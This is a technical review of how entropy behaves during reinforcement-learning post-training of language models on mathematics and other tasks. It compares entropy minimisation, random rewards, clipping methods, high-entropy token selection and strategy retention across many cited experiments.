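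The gains were also uneven. EM-FT added 23 points on MATH-500 but lost a point on AIME 2024, and SC-RL added 29 points on MATH-500 but none on AIME. A difference of a few points on AIME could be chance, but the pattern is what we would expect from the example, because the most common answer is more often wrong on hard problems.

Agarwal and colleagues also looked for the limits of their methods. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RLOO raised the mathematics average from 19.6% to 25.6%, while the three confidence methods reached only 19.9% to 20.5%. On a test of whether a model can predict a person's values from statements about them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved only slightly, from 65.9% to between 66.0% and 66.3%. They concluded that minimising entropy works when the model is already capable at the task and its confidence tracks correctness.

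They also lowered entropy without any training, by adjusting the logits just before sampling each token. The average mathematics score rose from 44.2% to 46.4% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and from 19.6% to 21.7% on the Llama model. These gains are evidence that a more decisive model makes fewer careless mistakes, but they are small compared with the 18-point gain from training. The two results aren't directly comparable because the models differ, but the gap suggests that training on confidence does more than make each token choice less random.

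*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* introduced Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), which comes closer to sharpening final answers. It minimises semantic entropy, the uncertainty that remains after treating answers with the same meaning as one. Without labels, EMPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 33.7% to 51.6% on mathematics benchmarks, and Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Because EMPO does not penalise differences in wording, it can reduce a model's uncertainty about the answer without making it write every solution the same way.

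In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested RENT, which also uses low entropy as the only reward, on six models and five benchmarks. They compared it with random rewards and with a reward for correct formatting alone. These controls matter because a base model can fail a question just by writing its answer in a form the checker can't read. For four benchmarks, they trained the models on the test questions without the answers. For the fifth, GSM8K, they used separate training questions, and most of the gains were small. The results are therefore better evidence that a model can sharpen its answers to the questions it trains on than that the sharpening carries over to new ones.

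### Gains from the opposite reward

If lower entropy caused these gains, raising entropy should undo them. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Wang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem using only an entropy bonus, with no reward for right answers and no KL penalty. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 39.8% to 63.8% after 60 steps, reproducing a result from earlier work on training with one example.

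Both scores come from tests in which the model always wrote its most likely token. Flattening the probabilities at a position doesn't change which token is most likely there, so the gain must have come from side effects of the update on shared parameters. Agarwal and colleagues note that training on an entropy bonus alone eventually ruins the model, whereas training to lower entropy converged. But a short run that either raises or lowers entropy can apparently raise a Qwen mathematics model's MATH-500 score from about 40% to well over 60%.

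One possible explanation is that these base models score far below their ability, and that many small changes are enough to make them finish a solution or present it properly. In support of this, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports large gains from one unlabelled example and about ten gradient steps, which is hardly enough to teach any mathematics. It uses a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch for the study on strictly decontaminated data, with benchmark questions removed, so the gains in mathematics, logic and programming can't come from memorised test answers. They most likely reflect abilities that the model already had from pretraining.

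This weakens the case for reading falling entropy as learning in the full sense. Rewarding confidence can make an existing ability more reliable, which is an improvement for a user who wants one answer. But RLVR can also make a right answer that the model gives 5% of the time more common than a wrong answer it gives 95% of the time, whereas rewarding confidence alone would make the right answer rarer.

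### Random rewards

Experiments with random rewards separate entropy from learning even more sharply, because the rewards contain no information about correctness. *Exploration vs Exploitation* describes a dispute among earlier papers over whether and why such rewards improve models. Shao and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards greatly improved Qwen mathematics models on MATH-500 but did not help several other model families as much. They attributed the gains to clipping, which they thought strengthened answers the model already favoured. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the Qwen models had probably seen much of MATH-500 in pretraining, and suggested that random rewards brought out memorised solutions. Oertell and colleagues (2025) found no consistent gains and blamed the way the experiments were run and evaluated.

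*Exploration vs Exploitation* tested the clipping explanation by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times on coin-flip rewards, with and without clipping. With clipping, entropy fell throughout, as Park and colleagues' theory predicts, and accuracy on MATH-500 sometimes declined. Without clipping, entropy rose and accuracy often improved, so neither clipping nor lower entropy can explain the gains in those runs.

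The rise in entropy without clipping may seem odd, since random rewards should push it up and down equally. They do to a first approximation, but a smaller second-order effect remains. With groups of $G$ answers and step size $\eta$, the expected change is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta H]\approx-\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,\Phi\,\eta^2$$

For a choice between two tokens with probabilities $\beta$ and $1-\beta$,

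$$\Phi=1+(1-2\beta)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

This is positive when $\beta$ lies between 0.176 and 0.824, so random updates lower entropy when the choice is fairly even and raise it when one token dominates. At an even split, an update in either direction makes the choice more certain. When one token has probability 0.9, raising its logit by 1 lowers entropy by 0.16 nats, but lowering it by 1 raises entropy by 0.22 nats. Language models are nearly certain at most positions, so random updates tend to raise entropy there.

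The paper also argues mathematically that clipping is too weak to act as a learning signal. With the experiment's settings, the average size of the unclipped update term is at least 17 times that of the upper clip's correction. This argument is less convincing than the experiment. Under random rewards, the unclipped term is positive as often as negative, so most of it cancels over many answers, while a small correction in a consistent direction would add up. If the whole correction pointed one way, it would match what remains of the unclipped term after about 300 answers.

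### Who benefits from a coin flip?

The paper's own explanation of the gains is called reward misalignment. It asks how much of the correct learning signal a coin flip destroys. If $n_c$ of the $G$ answers in a group are right, then with true rewards the right answers together score

$$n_c\left(1-\frac{n_c}{G}\right)$$

above the group average. With random rewards, the expected loss of this total and its variance are

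$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G},\qquad\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}$$

In a group of 16 answers with 12 right, correct rewards would put the right answers a total of 3 above the group average. If coin flips instead reward six right answers and two wrong ones, the right answers score exactly the average as a group, and the update gets no signal favoring them. If the flips reward seven right answers and one wrong one, the right answers score a total of 1 above the average, and the update happens to help.

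With 16 answers, the expected loss is 4 when 8 are right, 3 when 12 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. The variance also shrinks, so a strong model should train more smoothly on random rewards. This agrees with the accuracy curves, which fluctuated more for models that started near 50% than for those that started near 70%. But the formulas are symmetric, so a model with only 2 right answers has the same expected loss as one with 14. To separate weak models from strong ones, the paper also shows that when most answers are right, failing to reward right answers causes more of the damage than rewarding wrong ones.

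This explains why a strong model is harmed less, but not why any model should improve. The expected loss equals the entire correct signal, however many answers are right, so the average push towards right answers is zero and the gains need another cause. In clipped runs, the cause could be sharpening by a model that is already mostly right. In unclipped runs, where entropy rises, it could be the same kind of side effect as in Wang's experiment.

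The results do support the link to model strength. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the answers of a stronger reasoning model, improved on MATH-500 from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of unclipped training. At about step 150, its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped. It also improved with clipping, and its gradients did not explode. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve similarly. On past AIME problems, which are much harder, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without real progress for 20 passes through the data, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the larger QwQ-32B improved early on.

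The paper concludes that contamination does not account for the gains. The evidence shows that contamination alone is not enough to produce them, because the smaller Qwen model may have seen the same test questions and still failed to improve, but it doesn't show that the gains would appear without contamination. The paper describes the Llama model's base and teacher as contaminated on MATH-500, so contamination could also have contributed to the main success outside the Qwen family. Repeating the experiment with a model like the decontaminated one from the one-shot experiment would be a much better test.

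A fall in entropy is not a reliable sign that a model has learned something. Accuracy rose both in runs where entropy rose and in runs where it fell, and on hard problems lower entropy sometimes led to a worse policy.

### When rising entropy ruins a run

Rising entropy could be the greater danger, even if falling entropy is not always learning. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, from the company Layer 6 AI, provides the most direct evidence. Besides the question-answering runs on Qwen3-4B, it covers that model on a set of mathematics problems and a second model, Gemma3-4B, on two sets. The researchers counted a run as collapsed if its reward dropped by more than half within 50 updates and stayed that low for at least ten.

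In all four combinations of model and data, reward collapsed as entropy rose sharply. The researchers then retrained each combination with a filter that estimates how each token's update will change entropy. Discarding updates that would raise entropy too much kept all four runs stable to the end. Discarding updates with a large effect in either direction made all four collapse earlier than with no filter. On one of the Gemma3-4B datasets, collapse began at about step 500 without a filter and at about step 250 with this two-sided filter.

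The two-sided filter is a control for the possibility that the one-sided filter worked only by making the updates smaller. It removes even more of the updates but does harm, so the direction of the entropy change evidently matters. This also shows that these runs depended on updates that lower entropy, so a method that removes them indiscriminately could be dangerous.

However, the researchers chose settings that they knew would collapse. They set $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 9 in all four cases, compared with 0.28 in *DAPO*, so a token in a right answer could rise from a probability of 0.01 to 0.10 in one round before the clip stopped it. For Qwen3-4B they also set $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ to 0.9. Based on Park and colleagues' results, we would expect entropy to rise with such a loose upper clip. The study is good evidence about how runs fail when little limits entropy growth, but it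 doesn't show how often growth is the problem under ordinary settings. Entropy fell to near zero in the runs that Cui and colleagues and Jin and colleagues trained with the usual bounds.

It is also unclear whether entropy itself does the damage. The estimated entropy change is proportional to the importance ratio, so the filter tends to discard tokens whose probability has already risen sharply, and a normal clip would have excluded those tokens. Discarding them can't be the whole explanation, because the two-sided filter does so too. But rising entropy may be partly a symptom of updates that are too large.

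### From collapse to explosion and back

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book by a developer, reports both failures on the same task. In a series of runs, Verma trained Qwen3-4B as a search agent that answers factual questions by querying Wikipedia over several turns.

| Run | Entropy control | What happened to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | None | Fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps |
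| v2 | Large entropy bonus | Exploded, and the model wrote noise |
| v3 | Smaller entropy bonus | Found no stable level |
| v4 | Clip-Higher | Collapsed later than in v1 |
| v5 | Clip-Cov and Clip-Higher | Oscillated, then drifted from about 0.73 to 0.64 by step 750 |

In the first run, the answers in each group became similar, their rewards matched, and learning stalled, as the entropy view predicts. The second run failed in the opposite way. Only the fifth run, v5, stayed between the two extremes, and Verma found that it was also the most accurate of the five.

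The accuracy figures are uncertain. Verma first reported that v5 scored 66.7% on TriviaQA questions and 41.7% on Natural Questions, using about 36 questions from each set. With 500 questions from each, the scores fell to 55.6% and 35.0%, and a later evaluation gave 44.0% and 21.4%. Verma also credits the slow fall in entropy between steps 500 and 750 with gains of 5.6 and 8.4 points, but on 36 questions those are two and three more correct answers. The runs also differed in their rewards, so the entropy control may not be the only reason v5 did best. The table is better evidence of how each method affected entropy than of how much it improved accuracy.

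In Verma's later runs on a larger model, entropy fell to between 0.05 and 0.08 while validation accuracy was still rising. A rule that stopped training whenever entropy dropped below a fixed level would have ended the most successful of these runs. Verma had at first called this low entropy wasteful, but later decided that it was harmful only when validation accuracy had levelled off and the answers in each group no longer earned different rewards. This middle position is sensible because it treats much of the fall as learning and gives developers a way to notice when that is no longer true.

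The same book describes a case in which controlling entropy did not address the main problem. Verma trained Qwen3-14B to fix bugs in real software projects, rewarding it for passing each project's tests. In the first run, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and the model ended up writing answers of about four tokens. Adding Clip-Cov and a KL penalty kept the second run from collapsing. By the sixth run, after further changes to the loss, the rewards and the learning rate, training was stable for 146 steps, but the model was not learning to fix more bugs. Verma attributes this to the tasks being too hard for a model of this size.

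Preventing entropy from collapsing or exploding keeps a run going, but training can reinforce only the right answers the model finds. If the model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts will contain a success less than 0.1% of the time. Entropy can stay steady without raising that rate. Extra variety helps with such a task only if it makes a successful attempt more likely, and entropy averaged over all the tokens in an answer doesn't measure that.

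## The view that the location of uncertainty matters more than its amount

A third group of researchers thinks average entropy mixes useful uncertainty with useless uncertainty. Uncertainty between two ways of solving a problem may help a model discover something, unlike uncertainty between "so" and "thus". If they are right, a method that holds average entropy at a target may preserve the useless kind, and a fall in the average is not necessarily harmful.

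### Branching tokens

Suppose a model has just written $360=2^3\cdot3^2\cdot5$ and is about to begin the next sentence. It might write "Since" and argue from the exponents, "List" and write out the divisors, or "Wait" and check the factorisation. If each word has a probability of one third, the entropy is 1.10 nats. When the model had written only $2^3\cdot3^2\,\cdot$, it was almost certain to write 5 next, so the entropy was close to zero.

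Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, call the tokens at high-entropy positions "forking tokens". They had Qwen3-8B generate more than a million tokens to answer AIME problems. About half the positions had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% were above 0.672. Among tokens that appeared often, those with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which link two steps or introduce an assumption. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas.

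One experiment tested whether the uncertain positions matter more by using one sampling temperature for positions with entropy above 0.672 nats and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature at the uncertain positions hurt AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. This is partly expected, because a lower temperature hardly changes a choice that is already almost certain. Raising the temperature is a more informative test. It worked much better at the uncertain positions than at the others, where it could make the model write nonsense. This result supports the objection to a uniform entropy bonus.

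### Training on a fifth of the tokens

The main experiment used the *DAPO* recipe on three Qwen3 base models. In each batch, the training code ranked all positions by entropy and kept the gradient only for the top 20%. The scores are average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Base model | All tokens | Top 20% only | Change on AIME 2024 | Change on AIME 2025 |
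|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | +5.2 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | +7.7 | +11.0 |

Discarding 80% of the tokens did not hurt the smallest model and improved the larger two. Training the 8B model on only the discarded tokens made it much worse. Llama-3.1-8B also did better with this method than when trained on all tokens, but its AIME scores were so low either way that Wang, Yu and colleagues find that result less convincing.

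Confident tokens contribute little to an ordinary update anyway. Rewarding a token with probability $p$ pushes up its logit in proportion to $1-p$, so the push is 0.5 for a token at 0.5 but only 0.001 for one at 0.999. However, the gradient is large when the model happens to sample a rare token at a confident position. Removing these updates may be one reason the method helps, though the experiment does not isolate this effect. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) proposes selecting tokens by how surprising they are relative to the entropy at their position. A token with probability 0.05 is ordinary where the model is choosing among 20 equally likely words, but unusual where another word has the remaining 0.95.

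The experiment also changed the amount of entropy. Keeping 20% of the tokens led to higher average entropy than keeping 10%, 50% or all of them, from early in training until accuracy began to level off. The gains could therefore also support the view that running out of entropy limits accuracy.

Another possibility is that any fifth of the tokens would do. A random sample gives the same gradient on average as the full set, only with more noise. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, found that training on a random 20% recovered 97.8% of the accuracy of training on all tokens. They then compared several selections on Qwen3-8B-Base, using four mathematics benchmarks and repeated runs:

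| Tokens used | AIME | MATH | Four-benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8 | 71.8 | 34.4 |
| Random 20% | 8.1 | 70.9 | 33.7 |
| Highest-entropy 20% | 1.8 | 74.4 | 34.4 |

The high-entropy tokens were no better than the full set on average, and they did worst on AIME, where finding the right approach should matter most. The choice of tokens still matters, because the model learned almost nothing when trained on the lowest-entropy 20%. *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026) gives stronger support for entropy-based selection. Over three runs on text-only models, high-entropy tokens beat both a random selection and the full set. In models that also take images, they did about as well as a random selection.

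In both 8B experiments, selecting tokens by entropy made little difference to average accuracy. The large gains came from the 14B and 32B models, for which Wang, Yu and colleagues compared the method with training on all tokens but not with training on a random fifth. Training on a random fifth at those sizes would be the most useful missing control.

Li and colleagues think attention entropy is a better guide than next-token entropy. It measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the preceding text when it writes a token, and it was only weakly correlated with next-token entropy (−0.19). Training on the 20% of tokens with the lowest attention entropy was stable but levelled off early, while training on the highest 20% collapsed in five of eight runs. The best results came from keeping every token and gradually shifting weight from low to high attention entropy, which raised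 the average score from 34.4 to between 37.2 and 37.4.

### When an uncertain word is not a decision

High entropy at a position does not guarantee that the choice affects anything later. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model uncertain between "company" and "company's", which would count as a fork under an entropy threshold. The paper instead substitutes another likely token, has the model finish the answer several times, and checks whether the results change. This tests for a fork directly but requires generating many extra answers for each position.

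Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning phrases, which direct a solution, such as "let's try a different approach". They grouped phrases of three to five words by meaning and kept the groups that occurred in the most solutions. Most tokens in the planning phrases had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens belonged to a planning phrase. The rest included variations in wording and calculation. The exact share depends on their list of phrases, which they do not claim is complete. A calculation can also be a point of decision.

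Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, divide the entropy at a single position. They put connecting words and formatting tokens in one group and call everything else content. If the first group has total probability $s$, then

$$H=h(s)+s\,H_{\text{connective}}+(1-s)\,H_{\text{content}}$$

where $h(s)=-s\log s-(1-s)\log(1-s)$. The first term is the uncertainty about whether to write a connective at all, the second is about which connective to write, and the third is about the content.

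Suppose a model is equally likely to write a connective or content at one position. It has four equally likely connectives and is nearly sure of the content, with a content entropy of 0.08 nats, so the total entropy is 1.43 nats. At another position, the probability of a connective is only 0.02, a single connective accounts for that probability, and the content entropy is 1.34 nats, for a total of 1.41 nats. A rule that ranks positions by total entropy would put the first position higher, although the model is far more certain of the content there.

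In models trained on mathematics or on a stronger reasoning model's answers, connectives accounted for most of the entropy at 26% to 41% of the top-20% positions. In a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the choice of connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the first content token after it. So "Wait" and "Thus" lead to different continuations, at least for a word or so, but this does not establish that they lead to different methods or results.

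Papamichalis and Ruane also compared training with no entropy bonus, a bonus on all tokens, and a bonus on content alone. The three versions had similar pass@8. The test was weak because the models succeeded so rarely that most groups of answers gave no training signal. The study included no model larger than 3 billion parameters, so the balance between connectives and content may differ in larger ones.

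### Dividing the entropy of whole answers

Knowing where a model is uncertain does not tell us whether the uncertainty leads to right answers. Yu and colleagues therefore begin with the entropy of the whole answer, $Y$, and divide it by outcome and method. Let $p$ be the probability of a right answer and $Z$ the core strategy that a right answer uses. Then

$$H(Y)=h(p)+(1-p)\,H(Y\mid\text{wrong})+p\,H(Z\mid\text{right})+p\,H(Y\mid Z,\text{right})$$

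The four terms are:

- uncertainty about whether the model will succeed
- variety among its failures
- variety among its correct strategies
- variety of wording within each strategy

The formula follows from a basic rule of information theory. The uncertainty about an answer equals the uncertainty about which category it belongs to plus the average uncertainty that remains once the category is known. The full version also separates right answers reached by sound reasoning from right answers reached by faulty reasoning, because a checker that tests only the final number accepts both.

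Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. Its wrong answers are spread evenly over 1,000 texts. Its right answers are split evenly between an algebraic and a geometric method, each with 100 equally likely wordings. Two separate training runs each raise its accuracy to 90% and leave its wrong answers as varied as before. After the first run, the model still splits its right answers evenly between both methods, with the same wordings. After the second, it uses only the algebraic method, but with 200 equally likely wordings. The table gives each term in nats, rounded to two decimals.

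| Source of entropy | Before training | Both methods survive | Only algebra survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Variety among failures | 3.45 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Correct strategies | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Wording within a strategy | 2.30 | 4.14 | 4.77 |
| Total | 6.80 | 5.78 | 5.78 |

Both runs have the same accuracy and total entropy, but one has lost a solution method. A rule that controlled only total entropy could not distinguish them.

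Yu and colleagues measure the loss with an effective number of strategies, $e^{H(Z\mid\text{right})}$. Two equally common methods count as 2, a 90:10 split counts as 1.38, and a single method counts as 1. Retention is the value after training divided by the value before, which is 100% in the first run and 50% in the second. Eliminating mistakes or settling on one way of phrasing each method does not by itself lower retention.

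The average entropy per token also combines right and wrong answers, weighted by how often each occurs. If right answers average 0.2 nats per token and wrong ones 0.4, raising accuracy from 50% to 90% lowers the overall average from 0.30 to 0.22, even though neither kind of answer has become less varied. Some of the fall in entropy during training may therefore come from the model making fewer mistakes.

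### Six training objectives compared

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with six objectives: GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, EP-GRPO (which adjusts advantages according to entropy) and GTPO (which limits the growth in entropy from penalising confident answers). Each run made one pass through the same 8,000 problems, with eight answers to each. They also sampled answers to a fixed set of 200 problems during training and grouped the correct answers by strategy. A language model judged whether the reasoning was sound, and people checked the grouping independently.

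In this table, accuracy is the average over five mathematics benchmarks and pass@64 is for MATH-500.

| Objective | 3B accuracy | 3B pass@64 | 3B retention | 7B accuracy | 7B pass@64 | 7B retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.1 | 92.8 | 100 | 19.5 | 94.8 | 100 |
| GRPO | 24.4 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 31.7 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| *DAPO* | 24.4 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 33.4 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 27.8 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 28.6 | – | 93.5 |
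| KL-Cov | 23.4 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 35.7 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| EP-GRPO | 22.8 | 93.2 | 99.9 | 31.0 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 24.0 | 85.6 | 83.7 | 31.4 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

The accuracy ranking did not follow the entropy ranking, and it changed with model size. Clip-Cov had the highest accuracy at 3B and one of the lowest final entropies, while KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training and scored lower. GTPO drove entropy close to zero in the first quarter of training but still reached 61% on MATH-500 at 3B and 71% at 7B.

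The accuracy rankings are too noisy to support much more than this. The two AIME sets are small, and two other sets appear to have only about 40 problems each, yet each of these four counts as much towards the average as MATH-500. Clip-Cov's lead over GRPO at 3B comes mainly from a net five extra correct answers on these four sets. The results therefore rule out a strong link between entropy and accuracy in these runs, but chance could be hiding a moderate one.

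Right and wrong answers differ more clearly, with higher token entropy in wrong answers in all 12 trained models. Hard problems could explain this by producing both more uncertainty and more mistakes, so the researchers also compared right answers with wrong answers on the same 40 to 57 problems. The difference remained in all 12 models and was statistically clear in all but the two GTPO models. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found a similar pattern, with more high-entropy tokens in failed answers but almost no difference among low-entropy tokens. An entropy bonus may therefore mostly preserve the kind of uncertainty that accompanies mistakes.

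The models retained between 83.7% and 99.9% of their correct strategies. EP-GRPO at 3B lost almost none, so Yu and colleagues' conclusion that current RLVR methods narrow a model's reasoning is too strong in that case. Four of the six 3B models also had slightly higher pass@64 than before training, despite retaining fewer strategies. The loss was most clearly harmful for GTPO, which had the lowest retention and the lowest pass@64 at both sizes.

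Across the objectives, models that retained more strategies tended to solve more problems within 64 attempts. The rank correlation was 0.81 across only six models at 3B and 1.00 across only five at 7B. Without GTPO, the 3B correlation falls to 0.67. The researchers call this association exploratory, but it is still the most direct evidence for the view because it links a measure of useful variety to coverage in the same runs where average entropy failed to predict accuracy.

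The study also tested whether the covariance formula explains changes in average entropy. The formula predicted the direction of the change correctly in 42 of 44 intervals, and its size with a median error of 12.7%. The study then examined the tokens with positive covariance, which push entropy down. In wrong answers, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 70% to 99% of the total, compared with 5% to 18% in right answers. For GTPO, ties expanded the "top 1%" in wrong answers to nearly 60% of tokens. For the other methods, the concentration fits the earlier observation that unlikely tokens in wrong answers have the highest covariance scores.

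Clip-Cov at 7B failed late in training, so the table reports its results from step 3,600, before the failure. By step 4,000, answers were running to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format had fallen from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every group then contained only wrong answers, so GRPO had almost no signal to learn from and there were rarely tokens for Clip-Cov to act on. Steady entropy could not have revealed this problem, but answer length and the share of all-wrong groups could have. The paper gives two MATH-500 scores for the model at step 3,600, 60.8% and 72.8%, without explaining the difference.

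All these results come from one model family and one random seed. The researchers also did not measure the entropy of wording within a strategy, so they could not calculate how much of each fall came from each term in their formula. The decomposition is exact, but the experiments test only parts of the account built on it.

### Methods that act on meaning

If useful variety lies in strategies, training should measure or reward variety in meaning. Semantic entropy measures this variety by grouping texts with the same meaning and computing entropy over the groups. The result depends on how the texts are grouped, and grouping them by strategy requires a judge, so most methods use something simpler.

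Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, group answers by their final result. Their method, SENT, uses semantic entropy to order the training problems:

1. Sample eight answers to each problem from the starting model.
2. Group the answers that give the same final result, and compute the entropy over the groups from the answers' probabilities.
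3. Sort the problems from low to high entropy and divide them into two stages.
4. Train on the low-entropy stage first, then on the high-entropy one.

In the first example about the divisors of 360, the eight answers split three, four and one among three results, so the semantic entropy is 0.97 nats if all eight are equally probable. If all eight had given 24, it would be zero, whether the model had used one method or several. It would also be zero if all eight had given 6, so SENT would treat a problem the model always gets wrong as easy. This kind of semantic entropy measures disagreement about the result, so it cannot detect when the model loses a correct strategy.

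SENT also applies a KL penalty to low-entropy tokens, with a larger coefficient for those with high covariance, and leaves high-entropy tokens free to change. This follows the logic of branching tokens but keeps the confident tokens in the update. Cao and colleagues tested the parts separately on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. These are the means over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Average accuracy | pass@16 |
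|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.4 | 62.4 |
| Ordered problems only | 42.1 | 64.9 |
| Token penalties only | 43.3 | 67.0 |
| SENT | 43.8 | 68.7 |

Ordering the problems helped a great deal on its own but added only 0.5 points of average accuracy to the token penalties. Its effect on pass@16 is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists the same SENT configuration at 63.3% on AIME 2024, not 70.0%. With the lower figure, the gain from ordering would be 0.7 points instead of 1.8. The GRPO baseline is also weak. It scored 34.9% in the main comparison, below the untrained model's 37.8%, so part of SENT's advantage comes from avoiding that loss.

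Wang, Xu and colleagues act on planning phrases instead. Their method, HICRA, changes the advantage of each token in such a phrase to

$$A_{\text{HICRA}}=A+0.2\,|A|$$

In the example about 360, a planning token's advantage rises from 1.29 to 1.55 in a right answer and from −0.77 to −0.62 in a wrong one. On five text models, HICRA's average score across six benchmarks was 0.5 to 4.1 points higher than that of GRPO with Clip-Higher. On Qwen2.5-7B, a uniform entropy bonus lowered the average from 38.5 to 34.5, while HICRA raised it to 42.2. The 42.2 needs checking because HICRA and another method, Open-Reasoner-Zero, have identical results on four of the six benchmarks.

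During these runs, the semantic entropy of the planning phrases often rose while token entropy fell. Wang, Xu and colleagues interpret this as the model exploring more strategies as it becomes more reliable at routine steps. Their measure depends on how evenly the model uses different phrases across its answers, so it can rise when the model writes "let's check" and "alternatively" more often without solving any problem in a new way. HICRA also encourages planning phrases directly by giving each one extra credit, even in a wrong answer. Grouping complete solutions to the same problem by method, as Yu and colleagues did, would better test whether the number of strategies had grown.

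*Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) found that high-entropy tokens tend to cluster in short passages. If a method starts new branches at the most uncertain tokens during sampling, many of them begin in the same passage and explore much the same decision. Choosing branch points by the entropy of whole sentences spread them more evenly over the solution.

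## Does keeping entropy raise accuracy on unseen problems?

Methods that preserve entropy often score higher than ordinary GRPO on problems the model has not trained on. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov scored 2 to 6 points higher in their original tests. It is harder to show that the preserved entropy caused the gains. The best evidence that it did comes from AppWorld, where a model has to learn to operate unfamiliar apps. The evidence from competition mathematics is mixed.

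### What a fair test needs

A fair test would compare runs that differ only in entropy and repeat each run with several random seeds, since chance alone can move a score by several points. In Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, the scores of three runs of the same method had a standard deviation of up to 6 points, which is larger than many gains that other teams report from a single run.

Each run should also continue until accuracy levels off. Khatri and colleagues describe accuracy $R$ after $C$ hours of computation as

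$$R=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_0$ is the starting accuracy, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the time needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose two methods start at 30% and both have $B=1$. One has a ceiling of 50% and is halfway there after 1,000 hours. The other has a ceiling of 60% but takes 4,000 hours to get halfway. After 1,000 hours the first method leads by 40% to 36%. They draw level at 5,000 hours, and after 16,000 the second leads by 54% to 49%. Khatri and colleagues found that some real methods that led early had lower estimated ceilings. A model that keeps exploring may learn slowly at first, so a short test could underrate it.

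The test problems should be new to the model, because a model that has memorised an answer doesn't need exploration to find it. Researchers should use a separate set of problems to choose which saved models to test. They should test each model at the sampling temperature that suits it, because a high-entropy model may otherwise lose points to random mistakes that a lower temperature would prevent.

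### Equal entropy, unequal accuracy

Most comparisons fail the first condition, because every remedy also changes which tokens the model learns from, or how strongly. If entropy itself were responsible for the gains, methods that end with the same entropy should still reach similar accuracy. Jin and colleagues' results allow a rough check of this, because they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 19 ways on the same mathematics problems. One method, positive-advantage reweighting, gives tokens from right answers less weight when entropy is below 0.2 nats and more weight when it is above. The table shows seven of the runs, with average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and accuracy on LiveCodeBench, the programming test.

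| Method | Final entropy | Mathematics | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 12.4 |
| Positive-advantage reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1 | 7.2 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 7.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 7.9 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4 | 6.3 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0 | 5.9 |

Final entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.884 nats across the 19 runs, and its rank correlation with mathematics accuracy was about −0.06. The four methods that ended near 0.2 nats differ by 2.6 points in mathematics, almost as much as the 3.4 points between the best and worst of all 19 runs. Yu and colleagues' comparison of six objectives also found that the accuracy ranking did not follow the entropy ranking. Because each method has only one score, noise could hide a modest effect, but a strong one should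 have been visible.

The run that kept entropy near its starting value and overtook GRPO on AIME 2024 used the adaptive bonus with the higher target. Across all five benchmarks, it led GRPO by only 0.4 points. In programming, which was not part of the training, every entropy-preserving method in the table did much worse than GRPO, possibly because a single stray token can break a program.

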